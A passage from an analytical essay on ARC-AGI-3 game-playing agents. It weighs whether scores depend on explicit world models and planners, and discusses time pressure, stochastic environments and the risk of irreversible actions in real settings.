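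Other results suggest that performance depends on the whole system. NVIDIA (2026) tested a general coding agent, first used to speed up programs for graphics processors, on the public games. With Claude Opus 5 as its language model, the agent completed all 183 levels and scored 100%. NVIDIA contrasts this with about 30% for Opus 5 alone. However, that figure matches ARC Prize's verified score, and public games are easier to prepare for, so the two scores may not be comparable. The agent can also write and test code, and it has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, any of which could explain its higher score.

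Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reaches a similar view from the contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Frieder's agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It then stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, so that they aren't lost when the language model's context fills up. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, and Frieder attributes this to many choices in design, training and running the model, with no single decisive component. This is at most weak evidence against the second premise, because a component can be necessary even if no single component explains the score, and an agent that writes down confirmed rules for later use has a model of some kind.

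None of these comparisons tests the same language model with and without the ability to predict the results of its actions. Such an experiment would be hard to run because taking away the files and code would stop an agent from writing an explicit model but not from forming an implicit one, and deleting its reasoning after each turn, as the standard harness does, also removes its memory. For now, the evidence for the second premise is a correlation: agents that discover rules and plan with them come close to 100% in about as many actions as humans take, while brute-force exploration does far worse.

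### Two abilities, not necessarily two parts

Patsantzis writes of combining two "sets of capabilities", which is a claim about what the agent can do and doesn't require a separate planner and controller. Li and colleagues' robot has both parts and an explicit rule for switching between them. Frieder's agent has no learned policy for exploring and uses the same language model to try actions, work out rules and apply them. DRC, the network that learned to play Sokoban, uses the same weights to look ahead and to choose its moves.

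A single program can produce both kinds of behaviour as it runs. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a language model save memories, write reusable skills, and revise its own instructions while it plays. A saved skill is much like a stored reaction, and Frieder's reusable scripts could serve the same purpose.

It's also doubtful that a language model like Astra ever starts a game without a model of it. ARC Prize restricts the games to "core knowledge", meaning basic notions that people bring to any new situation. A language model is trained on text about a great many games, so it probably starts by assuming that some shapes are objects, that solid-looking lines may be walls and that a bar shrinking with every move is a bad sign. These assumptions can be wrong, as R-max's can, but they give the agent something to plan with on its first move. The first premise therefore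 looks weaker for agents with broad training than for Patsantzis's controller.

There are still good reasons to build two parts. Li and colleagues' bridge policy deals only with the door, so it should keep working if the light is somewhere else, and an engineer can correct the planner's model without retraining anything. A robot that must adjust its balance hundreds of times a second also can't wait for a language model to finish reasoning. But these reasons concern maintenance and speed, and apply just as much in a familiar environment.

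### What the games leave out

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the ARC-AGI-3 games require agents to deal with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, as real tasks do. That may be right, but real tasks also require other things. ARC Prize itself says that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

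The games put no time pressure on the agent. It can take as long as it needs to choose an action, and even the patrols move only when it takes a turn. Thinking still costs money, however. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for the semi-private set, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A robot in a busy corridor would also face time pressure, because the people walking towards it would reach it before it could finish writing a simulation of them.

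The method works well here because the game is deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong. On the slippery floor of the maze, where "up" fails one time in ten, even a good program would soon fail this test. The agent would have to estimate probabilities, which takes many more trials. Li and colleagues' robot also depends on predictable outcomes, since it concludes that it is stuck as soon as a skill fails. If moves sometimes fail by chance, one failure is weak evidence of a door. At the maze's failure rate, three in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand attempts, so it would be sensible to wait for the third, although the robot would then take longer to detect every real door.

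In some environments, an agent can also do harm that can't be undone. A bad move in ARC-AGI-3 loses points but does no lasting damage, so it makes sense to experiment. Li and colleagues mention that a robot capable of unsafe actions would need a restricted action set, but they don't take the matter further. This is an awkward gap in the argument, because the first premise says that a newcomer has to take actions whose results it can't predict. In a chemical plant or on a company's live database, an agent would need to know which of those actions could be disastrous before trying any of them. It would have to get that knowledge from something other than its own exploration, such as its training, its designers or a person it can ask.
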